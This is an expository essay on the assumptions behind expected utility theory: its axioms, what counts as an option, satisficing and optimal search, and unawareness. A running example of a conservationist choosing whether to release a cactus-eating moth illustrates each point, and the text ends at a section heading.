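# Limits of Expected Utility Theory: Known Options, Known Preferences and Fixed Decision Rules

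## What expected utility theory takes as given

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under it, a rational agent assigns a number to how much she values each possible outcome of an option, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory to explain consumer choice and the demand for insurance, political scientists use it to study voting, and many philosophers consider it the leading account of what it is to choose suitable means to one's ends.

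Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces expected utility theory to gambling. In their 1654 letters, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked with the average sum of money a gamble would pay. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, because an extra sum seems to matter less to a person who already has a lot, and because most people would pay only a small price for some imaginable gambles with an infinite average payout. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, developed the modern versions and showed how to recover utilities from an agent's preferences.

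### Options, states and outcomes

An option (or act) is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be that she does not control and that affects what an option leads to. An option and a state together fix an outcome. If there are m states, and option A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, O₂ in state S₂ and so on, the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

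where p is the agent's probability for a state, usually understood as her degree of belief in it, and u is the utility she attaches to an outcome.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or continue having the cactus uprooted by hand. Steele and Stefánsson name the outcomes but don't assign them utilities, so suppose that her utility is 100 if the cactus is gone, 20 if it thrives, and 0 if it thrives and she has also wasted resources on the moth.

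| | Moth eats the cactus if released | Moth does not eat the cactus if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated (100) | Cactus thrives, resources wasted (0) |
| Keep to the status quo | Cactus thrives (20) | Cactus thrives (20) |

If she thinks the moth has an even chance of success, release scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The status quo scores 20 whether or not the moth would have succeeded. For any probability p of success, release scores 100p, so it scores higher than the status quo whenever p exceeds 0.2. The case is based on Australia in the 1920s, where a released moth eradicated the cactus, though some other imported pest controls there ended badly.

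The agent has to choose the columns of such a table carefully. The moth's appetite for cactus does not depend on whether she releases it, so it can serve as a state. But a smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use her own lifespan as the state, because quitting changes how long she is likely to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that Savage's version of the theory needs a different set of states here, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version avoids the problem by using the probability of each state given the option.

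### The axioms and what they prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. In the conservationist example, we can set the utility of eradication at 100 and that of the wasteful failure at 0. If she is indifferent between a thriving cactus for certain and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of eradication and a 0.8 chance of the wasteful failure, then a thriving cactus has utility 20. The threshold of 0.2 in the example is therefore her own point of indifference, which was already used to set the utilities. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding ten gives 210, 50 and 10 but leaves the threshold at 0.2.

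This method works only if her preferences hang together. Say that an agent weakly prefers A to B if she likes A at least as much as B. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are then:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, she weakly prefers A to B or weakly prefers B to A. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she weakly prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise.
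- Independence: if she weakly prefers A to B, then for any C and any p she weakly prefers a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise to a lottery giving B with probability p and C otherwise.

The theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that can be built from them. An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A further technical assumption is that she treats compound lotteries, whose prizes include further lotteries, as equivalent to simple ones with the same overall chances.

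The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave her worse off. Suppose she owns A, and she weakly prefers B to A and C to B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She trades A for B, then B for C, and then pays a little money to trade C for A. She now has what she started with, minus the money. The argument assumes that she will swap whenever she finds the new item at least as good as the old one.

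Continuity is more often doubted. Few people would say they would accept even a tiny risk of death for ten dollars, though, as noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Many philosophers criticize completeness, arguing that a rational person may have no preference between some options.

### Savage's probabilities

A von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery specifies the probability of each outcome, but nobody can tell the conservationist the chance that the moth will eat the cactus. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts with only states and outcomes. It treats an act as a function from states to outcomes (a row of the table) and derives the probabilities from her preferences between acts.

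Her probability that the moth would eat the cactus can be measured by offering her a choice between a bet that wins a prize if it would and a bet that wins the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the bet on the moth, she thinks its success is more likely than heads. Bets on several tosses allow a more precise measurement. Four tosses can come out in 16 sequences, and if she does not mind which one she bets on, each has a probability of 1/16 for her. If she prefers the bet on the moth to a bet covering 12 of the sequences, but prefers a bet covering 13 to the bet on the moth, her probability for the moth's success is between 0.75 and about 0.81. More tosses would narrow this range further.

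Savage needs six axioms for this. The agent's preferences over acts are complete and transitive. States in which two acts have the same outcome do not affect her preference between them (the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence). Her ranking of outcomes is the same in every state. The size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. She strictly prefers at least one act to another. Finally, the states can be divided into events so small that changing an act's outcome on any one of them, however good or bad the new outcome, leaves a strict preference unchanged. Savage proves from these axioms that there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, on which she prefers acts with higher expected utility.

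Savage's result is strong, but it depends on a very large set of acts. The agent must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including many that nobody could perform. One such act assigns the outcome in which the moth eradicates the cactus to the state in which the moth would leave it alone. Thoma gives the example of an act that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. It is hard to see how a rational agent could form preferences over such acts, or why she should, but the proof requires these preferences.

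### Three assumptions

James March's textbook *A Primer on Decision Making* describes rational choice as a procedure that depends on the answers to four questions: which actions are possible (alternatives), what might follow from each and how likely it is (expectations), how valuable those consequences are to the decision maker (preferences), and how she is to choose among the alternatives given the values of their consequences (the decision rule).

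Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, so they don't have to be given separately. The list of possible states does have to be given, but it is part of describing the options, because an option assigns an outcome to each state. An agent therefore needs options, preferences and a decision rule before it can apply the theory.

Expected utility theory assumes that, before she chooses, the agent has a list of everything she could do, with each option described by the outcome it yields in each state or by the probabilities of its outcomes. These options form the domain of the preference relation, which is the set of acts or lotteries that the axioms cover. Savage's domain also contains acts that nobody could perform, so the agent must also know which acts are open to her. No axiom governs how an option gets into the domain. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a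 modern conservationist might consider a targeted chemical treatment. Comparing 50 with 20 would not reveal that this row is missing. The agent's beliefs about what is available matter just as much. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who prefers eloping with Juliet to death but takes poison because he does not know that she is alive.

The assumption of known preferences is that the agent already ranks everything in the domain, that this ranking (the preference relation) satisfies the axioms, and that it stays the same during the decision and across equivalent ways of describing the options or asking about them. Completeness and transitivity are explicit axioms, but stability and indifference to wording are built into the notation, which uses one relation over options rather than a separate relation for each moment and phrasing. *Rationality, Preferences,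 and Utility Theory* counts both among the further assumptions that economists make about preferences, usually implicitly, and explains that "given" preferences are known and fixed before the individual chooses.

The assumption of a fixed decision rule is that the agent applies one rule, maximizing expected utility, to every decision and can work out which option it picks. The theorem shows that a ranking with certain properties has a numerical form. It does not show that she should take the top-ranked option, which is a separate instruction added to the theorem. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) compares the expected-value rule with a max-min rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The conservationist's worst outcome is 0 if she releases the moth and 20 if she does not, so max-min favours the status quo, while expected utility at even odds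 favours release. A defender of the theory can answer that a follower of max-min violates continuity, since she would choose a thriving cactus for certain over any lottery with even the slightest chance of the wasteful failure. That is correct, but the choice of rule then depends on the case for continuity.

Simon describes models of rational choice as commonly taking as fixed the set of alternatives, the link from alternatives to pay-offs, and the ordering of pay-offs, "which are not themselves the objects of rational calculation". He objected that the classical models require too much of the chooser, who must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs consistently and, to use the expected-value rule, give each outcome a definite probability. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

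### Three readings of the theory

Whether an objection to these assumptions succeeds depends on what the theory is for. On a descriptive reading, the theory predicts and explains what people do, so evidence about how they actually decide bears directly on it. March describes how a fully rational manager would assign staff to jobs. The manager would consider every possible definition of the tasks, every possible employee and every possible assignment, with the trade-offs between profit, reputation and social goals settled in advance. Even ten people and ten fixed jobs allow more than 3.6 million assignments. March writes that virtually no one believes any person or organization decides this way, although he grants that the pure theory makes some aggregate predictions well, such as that a higher price usually lowers demand.

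On a normative reading, the theory is a standard of rationality, and people's failure to meet it doesn't refute it, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. An objector has to show that a person could fall short of the standard without being irrational. Within this reading, Thoma distinguishes between using the theory to judge choices and using it to guide them. The theory might be good for judging choices but poor for guiding them if most people are bad at working out expected utilities and would do better with simpler methods. The objection that computing expected utilities takes too much effort therefore counts against the theory as a guide, but may not count against it as a standard for judging choices.

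On a representational reading, probabilities and utilities are a compact way to write down a pattern of preferences. Savage presented his theory in this spirit. Utility then indicates where something stands in the agent's ranking, and she need not calculate anything, so the difficulty of the calculation is no objection. Inconsistent preferences are a much more serious problem, because an agent who violates the axioms has no utility function. One response is to redescribe the options. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, splitting A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" removes the cycle. But the same method removes any violation, so a theory protected in this way rules nothing out. John Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, which requires a view of rationality that goes beyond the axioms.

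Defenders can also treat the assumptions as limits on where the theory applies, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* does. On this view, it is not irrational to deliberate over one's preferences or to be unable to rank some alternatives. The theory concerns people who already have a suitable ranking, and it is rational for them to choose according to it. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how many real decisions meet these conditions.

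### The Allais and Ellsberg violations

The most famous counterexamples to expected utility theory are of a different kind. In Maurice Allais's problem (1953), many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so the two preferences together violate independence. Daniel Ellsberg's urn (1961) holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices.

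In both cases the experimenter supplies the options and people have definite preferences between them, but those preferences violate an axiom about how they should fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to such findings a family of rival theories that all give up the independence axiom. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory (2013), for example, lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, but it still starts with a list of acts and a complete ranking of them.

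## What counts as an option, and how options are found

In the Allais and Ellsberg problems, the experimenter writes the list of options. Elsewhere, the agent has to write it herself. She may include acts that she cannot perform, and she may leave out good ones because she has not looked for them.

### Acts the agent may be unable to perform

The expected utility formula can assign a value to any proposition, including ones the agent can't make true. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected utility. Nobody ought to bring this about now, because it is impossible to do so. The theory therefore needs a separate account of which propositions are options.

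In 1965 Richard Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The philosopher David Lewis gave a stricter definition in 1981, in which an agent's options are the most specific propositions she can make true at will. They describe different ways she might act and form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. If she can choose between a red ticket and a blue one, "buy a ticket" is not specific enough to be an option.

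Hedden objects to both with the case of Jane, a hiker who comes to a creek. She can ford it, head upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording would be best, and she is able to do it, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Suppose that getting across has utility 100 for her, heading upstream 60, turning back 30 and being swept away −200, and that she gives herself a 60% chance of success. Fording the creek includes reaching the other side, so she cannot be swept away if she fords it, and the expected utility of fording is 100. The expected utility of deciding to ford is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20, which is worse than turning back. Fording is therefore the recommended option if it is on the list, but heading upstream is recommended if deciding to ford is listed instead.

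Jane surely should not wade in. She cannot know that fording is her best option, nobody would call her irrational for staying out of the water, and nobody would predict that a rational person with her doubts would try it.

It is less clear that the case refutes Lewis. Schwarz's blog post *What are our options? (again)* defends him with a simpler example, in which Bob suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. If turning on the light by pressing the button were one of Bob's options, his other options would have to cover the remaining possibilities, including those in which the button is not a light switch, and he cannot make any of those true. So turning on the light is not an option on Lewis's definition, and neither is fording the creek. But the same reasoning rules out nearly everything else. Merely pressing the button is not an option either, because if Bob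 can do that, he can also make true the more specific claim that he presses a button which is a light switch. The most specific things he can make true all include facts he has no control over, so they never form a partition, and in many ordinary situations Lewis's definition leaves the agent with no options at all.

### Options as decisions

Hedden sets three conditions on options:

- Ability: the agent is able to do it.
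- Belief: she believes that she is able to do it.
- Dependence on the mind: any agent with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

The case of Jane's twin motivates the last condition. The twin has exactly the same beliefs and desires as Jane but is too weak to cross her own creek. If an agent's options were whatever she can actually do, Jane ought to ford the creek and her twin ought to go home, but neither could tell which of the two she was. If both went home, only Jane would be open to criticism.

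The obvious definitions each fail at least one condition.

| Proposed options | Ability | Belief | Dependence on the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she can do | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Whatever she believes she can do | Not met | Met | Met |
| Whatever she knows she can do | Met | Met | Not met |

Hedden concludes that an agent's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make then, and that outward acts such as fording a creek are never options. Which decisions she can make seems to depend only on her mind. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's view, for example, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes the decision would fail. If she knows what she believes, she also knows which decisions she can make.

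The proposal also settles some other puzzles. A professor is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, declining second best, and accepting without writing it worst. The professor could write the article but expects to procrastinate. If the rows of the table are "accept" and "decline", declining wins. If the rows are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", accepting and writing wins. The theory thus gives contradictory advice depending on how finely the options are divided. If the options are decisions, there is only one list, and the best decision on it, given what the professor expects, is to decline. The professor may still deserve criticism for weak self-control, but not for declining.

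Decisions can also have consequences of their own. Suppose a believer thinks that God punishes people for deciding to skip church, but not for oversleeping. Staying at home may have a high expected utility for her, since she might do so by oversleeping, but deciding to stay at home has a low one. It would be odd to recommend staying at home when it looks good only if she does not choose it.

### Demons and unexpected deaths

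The weak point is the claim that the available decisions depend only on the agent's mind. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a demon who watches a person's brain and steps in if she is about to make a particular decision. She cannot make that decision, even though her beliefs and desires are the same as they would be without the demon. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone in this position.

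Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that the demands of rationality apply even to someone who would be stopped from making certain decisions. Suppose a man is deciding whether to invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from choosing the woodchipper but doesn't care about his finances. If he buys the tickets, the angel does nothing, and it still seems right to criticize him for not investing. Hedden later exempted people from these demands only when a demon would block the option that looks best. Koon answers with an imp who would block only the decision to invest. The man would still be irrational to pick the woodchipper over the lottery tickets, so some demands of rationality must still apply to him.

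A second argument replaces the demons with an ordinary accident. For any person at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by a bus and has no time to decide anything. The ability condition implies that this duplicate has no options. The condition that options depend only on the mind then implies that the original person has none either. The argument applies to everyone who needs time to make a decision, however options are defined. Koon gives up the condition that options depend only on the mind and keeps the ability condition, because without it the theory would tell people to do things they cannot do, such as cure cancer.

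This seems right, but it shows only that no list can be fully open to the agent's inspection and contain only things she is able to do. It does not show that Jane should evaluate fording instead of an attempt to ford. Koon's own proposal also avoids acts like fording a creek. Each option is a complete combination of the smallest movements the agent can control, with one movement for each muscle or mental faculty. Such options exclude one another and leave nothing out, but there are far too many to list. Hedden later dropped the belief condition. A person may believe that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon without being certain of it, and the condition would put "walk the tightrope" on her list with no allowance for a fall.

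### Trying to act

Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002) starts from the same gap between choosing an act and performing it. Maximizing the expected utility of ordinary acts makes sense only if the agent is certain to succeed in whatever she chooses, an assumption Pollock calls action omnipotence. Suppose someone would enjoy a film more than an evening with a book, but thinks there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. She should take the strike into account, but the expected utility of going to the film leaves it out, because it covers only what happens if she gets there.

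Decision analysts usually replace the act with something the agent is surer of being able to do. Pollock doubts that anything suitable exists. Deciding to run for Congress might anger a man's wife even though she would be excited once he was running, so the consequences of the decision are a poor guide to whether he should run. Trying seems a better substitute than deciding, but someone who has watched a wooden block burn to nothing cannot try to paint it red. People always decide before they act, so they can never be certain that they will still be able to try when the time comes.

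Pollock therefore changes the formula and leaves ordinary acts on the list. The value of an act A becomes

P(she can try A) × [EV(trying A) − EV(doing nothing, given that she can try A)]

where EV is expected utility as usually defined. Suppose an agent will receive $10 whatever she does. Act A would bring another $10 and is sure to succeed if she tries it, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try. Act B would bring another $1 and is certain to be possible. The formula gives A a value of 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B a value of 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, so she should choose A. Multiplying the whole payment by the chance of being able to try would give 10 for A and 11 for B, which is the wrong order.

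Pollock shows that this is equivalent to applying the standard theory to conditional policies of the form "try to do A if you can". In the example, the expected payment is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = $15 for the policy for A and $11 for the policy for B. So expected utility theory can still handle the problem, but it now ranks policies rather than acts.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) adds the requirement that every different thing the agent could do should correspond to a different option, which makes the options harder to list. An experienced marksman who adjusts his aim precisely to the wind in effect chooses among thousands of positions of his joints. He could not describe these positions, let alone be certain which he can adopt. Treating decisions as the options instead doesn't help, because "he decides to shoot at the target" fits all of the positions equally well. It also leaves the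 doubt about ability, since people can be unsure what they have decided or whether they have the willpower to decide it.

Jeffrey's second model of options identifies an option with a set of probabilities for what the agent will end up doing. Choosing to move left might amount to an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put. Schwarz thinks that this model is close to the truth but that it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. His solution borrows from robotics. A robot has a fixed set of motor commands, and it can learn how likely each command is to move it left on a dry or slippery floor. On this view, an agent's options are internal labels for the control states that start her actions. The labels don't describe the world, so she can be certain which one she has chosen but unsure what will follow. Demons remain a problem, and Schwarz restricts the theory to agents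 who have full control over their decisions.

In practice, little of this changes how people should draw up a decision table. Jane can write "try to ford the creek" instead of "ford the creek" and add a column for failure. Doubt about one's abilities is uncertainty about outcomes, which expected utility theory handles well once the rows are properly described. But a marksman's nervous system and a robot's designer have already supplied the commands, and Pollock explicitly leaves open where the set of alternatives comes from. A house seller waiting for offers, or a conservationist wondering whether there is a better way to kill cactus, does not yet have all the alternatives.

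### Satisficing

In a 1955 paper, Herbert Simon distinguishes the alternatives open to an agent from the ones she considers, and describes how she might choose without seeing the full set. The method, called satisficing, starts with an aspiration level that divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He examines offers one at a time and takes the first that meets that price, without asking whether a better one might come later.

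When outcomes are uncertain, the rule is to find an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The conservationist from the previous section might set her aspiration level at 50. Releasing the moth could lead to a utility of 0, and the status quo leads to 20, so neither is good enough. In Simon's account, her aspiration level may then fall, and once it reaches 20 she will keep the status quo. Or she may consider more alternatives and perhaps find the chemical treatment. More persistent agents rely more on searching for alternatives than on lowering their aspirations. If satisfactory alternatives are easy to find, her aspiration level rises or her search narrows.

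An agent can also set a separate minimum for each thing she cares about. Someone choosing a job might want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and accept the first job that meets all three minimums. She doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so she doesn't need a complete ranking of jobs.

The rule can save a great deal of work. Simon roughly estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, has 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for a clearly winning position and checked the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

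One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replies that the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before he sees the next, and that rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a good enough approximation if extra money soon stops mattering much to him. Neither reply applies to a seller who has both offers at the same time and wants the extra money, and he would be making a mistake if he satisficed.

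Simon's 1956 model applies the idea to a much simpler organism. As *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes it, the organism's only goal is to eat. It can store a limited amount of energy, and it explores either a plane with scattered heaps of food or a maze of branching paths. It searches when its energy falls below the level it needs, goes to food and eats when it sees some, and rests when its need is met.

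How well this works depends on the surroundings. Suppose that one in 10,000 forks in the maze has food, that each step brings 1,000 new forks into view, and that the organism can see three steps ahead and can go 100 steps without eating. It starves only if no food comes into view during 97 steps, which has a probability of 0.9999 raised to the power of 97,000, or about 0.00006. The organism doesn't need to estimate probabilities or rank one heap of food above another. If food were a hundred times rarer, an organism following the same rule would starve about nine times in ten.

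### Search as an expected utility problem

Economists have a strong reply to Simon. Searching is itself a choice that uses time and other resources and has uncertain benefits, so an agent can use expected utility theory to work out how long to search. She can then derive her aspiration level from that calculation instead of using it as a substitute.

Simon works out such a case in an appendix. The seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the price he can expect if he refuses that day's offers and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose he has three days, and the best offer each day is equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. On the last day he must take the best offer he gets, which averages $15,000. On the second day he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, which raises the price he can expect to about $16,700. On the first day he should refuse anything below that,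 so he should accept only $20,000. His aspiration level falls from day to day, much as Simon describes, but here it falls because he has less time left.

Martin Weitzman gave a more general solution in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). An agent faces a number of closed boxes. Each costs a known amount c to open and contains a prize X, whose value she doesn't know but whose probability distribution she does. The contents of one box tell her nothing about the others. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, and keeps the best prize she has found. Each box has a reservation value z, which solves

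c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize would improve on a sure z, counting a worse prize as no improvement. So if she already had a prize worth z, she would be indifferent between stopping and opening this box.

Suppose a box costs 10 to open and contains 100 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. Let z be the amount an agent must already have for opening the box to leave her, on average, no better or worse off. Then 10 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 80. If she has 80 and opens the box, she ends up with 100 half the time and keeps her 80 the other half. That averages 90, or 80 after the cost.

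Weitzman proved that the agent should open the boxes in descending order of z, and stop as soon as the best prize she has found is worth at least as much as the highest z among the boxes still closed. The box she should open first may not be the one she should choose if she could open only one. Suppose a second box also costs 10 and contains 60 for certain, so that its reservation value is 50. If she could open only one box, she should choose this one, which would leave her with 50, against an average of 40 for the risky box. But when she can open both, she should start with the risky box because its z is higher. Half the time she finds 100 and stops with 90 after costs. Otherwise she opens the safe box and is left with 40, so her average is 65. If she starts with the safe box, her best average is 60, which she gets by opening the risky box afterwards. The risky box is worth opening first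 because a good result makes further search unnecessary.

Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, extend the reply to cover the time spent computing a solution. They compare a colonel who needs three days to produce a brilliant battle plan with one who can produce a riskier plan in under three hours. If time matters enough to the general, the riskier plan is the better solution. They also argue that an agent who cares about computing time can never guarantee that she has found the best solution, because checking for a better one takes time and so makes the result worse. She can only aim for the highest expected utility. But working out how much to compute also takes computing, which threatens a regress.

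These results show that expected utility theory can recommend stopping at a "good enough" option. In Weitzman's problem, the agent can lack a great deal of information about the prizes and still maximize expected utility. This answers the objection in *A simple satisficing model* that searching for alternatives is at odds with a theory that assumes complete information about all of them.

She still needs a list of the boxes, the cost of opening each one and the probability distribution of its contents. The model therefore still assumes known options, but these are now the boxes rather than the prizes. No equation can give a reservation value to a box she has never thought of. She can also lose by getting the distribution wrong. If the risky box really contains 100 only one time in ten, its reservation value is 0, not 80. An agent who holds a prize of 60 and believes the chance is one half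 will pay 10 to open it, for an average improvement of only 4. Simon makes a similar point about the house seller, who needs virtually complete information about future offers to calculate the best acceptance price. A seller without that information can start high, watch the offers that come in and adjust.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Satisficing*, which surveys more than 60 years of research. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the alternatives, outcomes and probabilities are known, but it can outperform more complex strategies when they are not, or when nobody can compute the best choice. This is a reason to judge a stopping rule by its results in a particular environment. Satisficing is not better in general, because a badly chosen aspiration level can end a search too early or prolong it needlessly.

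### How many options people think of

Experiments on open-ended problems suggest that people don't reliably think of the good options, so an incomplete list can do harm. In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987), Charles Gettys and colleagues asked people to propose actions for problems such as a university parking shortage. Individual participants missed many important actions that others in the study proposed.

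*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports four studies of decisions in which the full set of good alternatives is not obvious. In the first, people came up with fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. If quality has no effect on which alternatives come to mind, a person who lists fewer than half of them will miss the best one more often than not, and she cannot then choose it, however carefully she compares expected utilities. In the other three studies, using people's objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives they created, so a better method of search would have found some of the missing options.

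People do not always accept a list of options as given. Simon reports presenting students and friends with a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. They were extremely reluctant to choose only from the options allowed and tried to invent safer ones. The trial was informal and he reports no numbers, but it fits his suggestion that people look for more options when none of the existing ones is satisfactory.

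The results are quite different when people have had a lot of practice at a task. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Gary Klein and colleagues asked players at two skill levels to think aloud while choosing a move in four difficult positions. The first moves they considered were much better than moves picked at random from the legal ones. In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed 85 handball players scenes from matches, freezing each scene when the player with the ball had to act. The players named the first option that came to mind, then any others they could think of, and finally chose one. Earlier options tended to be better than later ones, and players who generated more options were more likely to abandon their first choice.

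A short list of options may be enough for a skilled player, and a longer search can make the final choice worse. Chess and handball players have seen thousands of similar positions and quickly learned how their choices turned out. Someone trying to solve a parking shortage or choose a career has usually had little such practice, and so has less reason to trust the first options that come to mind.

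## Possibilities and options nobody has thought of

Someone choosing a career may leave out a good option that she would recognize at once if a friend mentioned it. She may also leave out a state of the world, such as an illness that would make one of the jobs impossible. Decision theorists call both unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can be unaware of something because nobody has the concept yet, or because it has slipped her mind. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the alternative was to import coal. The choice was arguably right, but the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it, the effect on the climate.

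### Unawareness and low probability

A conservationist who sees a one-in-a-million chance that the moth will attack wheat can put that state in her table and multiply its utility by its probability. If she is unaware of the possibility, she can't include it in the calculation because she has assigned it neither a utility nor a probability.

Being unaware of an event also differs from giving it probability zero. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and gives a test based on preferences. An event is null for an agent if changing an act's outcome in that event never affects her preferences. If she gives an event probability zero, the event is null but its negation is not, because she is certain of the negation and cares what she gets if it is true. If she is unaware of the event, both the event and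 its negation are null.

An experimenter cannot run this test by offering someone a bet on the event, since the offer would make her aware of it. Schipper's example is an investor who is thinking of buying a firm and may not have noticed some of the liabilities in the contract's fine print. "Buy the firm" is the same act for her whatever the clauses she missed contain, so changing them does not affect her preference.

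### Small worlds

Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler 2012) explains that in a small world, the agent can lay out her decision in a table of given states, acts and consequences that contains everything relevant to her choice. Each state stands for a set of more detailed states. For instance, "the moth eats the cactus" covers both wet and dry years. Grouping them this way does no harm if the conservationist doesn't care about rainfall, although thinking about droughts might improve her estimate of the moth's chances.

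In a small world, the agent is unsure only which of the listed states is the true one. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, call this state uncertainty and distinguish it from three other types:

- Ethical uncertainty: she cannot assign precise utilities to the outcomes. The conservationist may not know how bad it would be to lose a native plant. ("Ethical" covers anything that matters to the agent, not only morality.)
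- Option uncertainty: she does not know exactly what outcome an act has in each state. Even if the moth eats the cactus, she may not know whether the roots will survive.
- State space uncertainty: she is unsure how to draw up a complete list of states.

Bradley and Drechsler conclude that reducing any of these to uncertainty about states makes that uncertainty more severe. The conservationist, for example, could split "the moth eats the cactus" into a state in which the roots survive and one in which they die, so that release has a definite outcome in each. She may have had a reasonable estimate of how likely the moth is to eat the cactus, but she would now also need a probability that the roots survive, and she may have no basis for one.

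Drechsler shows that an agent who dislikes option uncertainty will be biased towards the status quo if the status quo has none. A conservationist with this aversion might keep uprooting cactus by hand even when a small-world calculation favours the moth.

### The moth and the native plants

In the original cactus example, releasing the moth scored 50 and the status quo 20. Suppose that before releasing it, the conservationist sees a moth land on a native plant and realizes that the moth might become a pest itself. She splits failure, which had a probability of 0.5, into harmless failure (probability 0.3, utility 0) and failure in which the moth eats native plants (probability 0.2, utility −150). Releasing the moth now scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−150) = 20, the same as the status quo. Then a colleague suggests a targeted chemical treatment, which is worth 30 to her in every state.

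| | Moth eats the cactus if released (0.5) | Moth fails harmlessly (0.3) | Moth eats native plants instead (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 100 | 0 | −150 | 20 |
| Keep to the status quo | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Use the chemical | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The recommendation changed from release to a tie, and then to an option that was not in the original table, because the first two tables were incomplete. Her arithmetic was correct, and her estimate of the moth's chance of eating the cactus never changed.

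A defender of expected utility theory can reply that the agent chose the best option each time, given what she had thought of, and that nobody can do better. This is a good defence of her rationality, but she still needs to know how to revise her probabilities when she thinks of something new, and what to do if she suspects that she hasn't thought of everything relevant.

### Refinement and expansion

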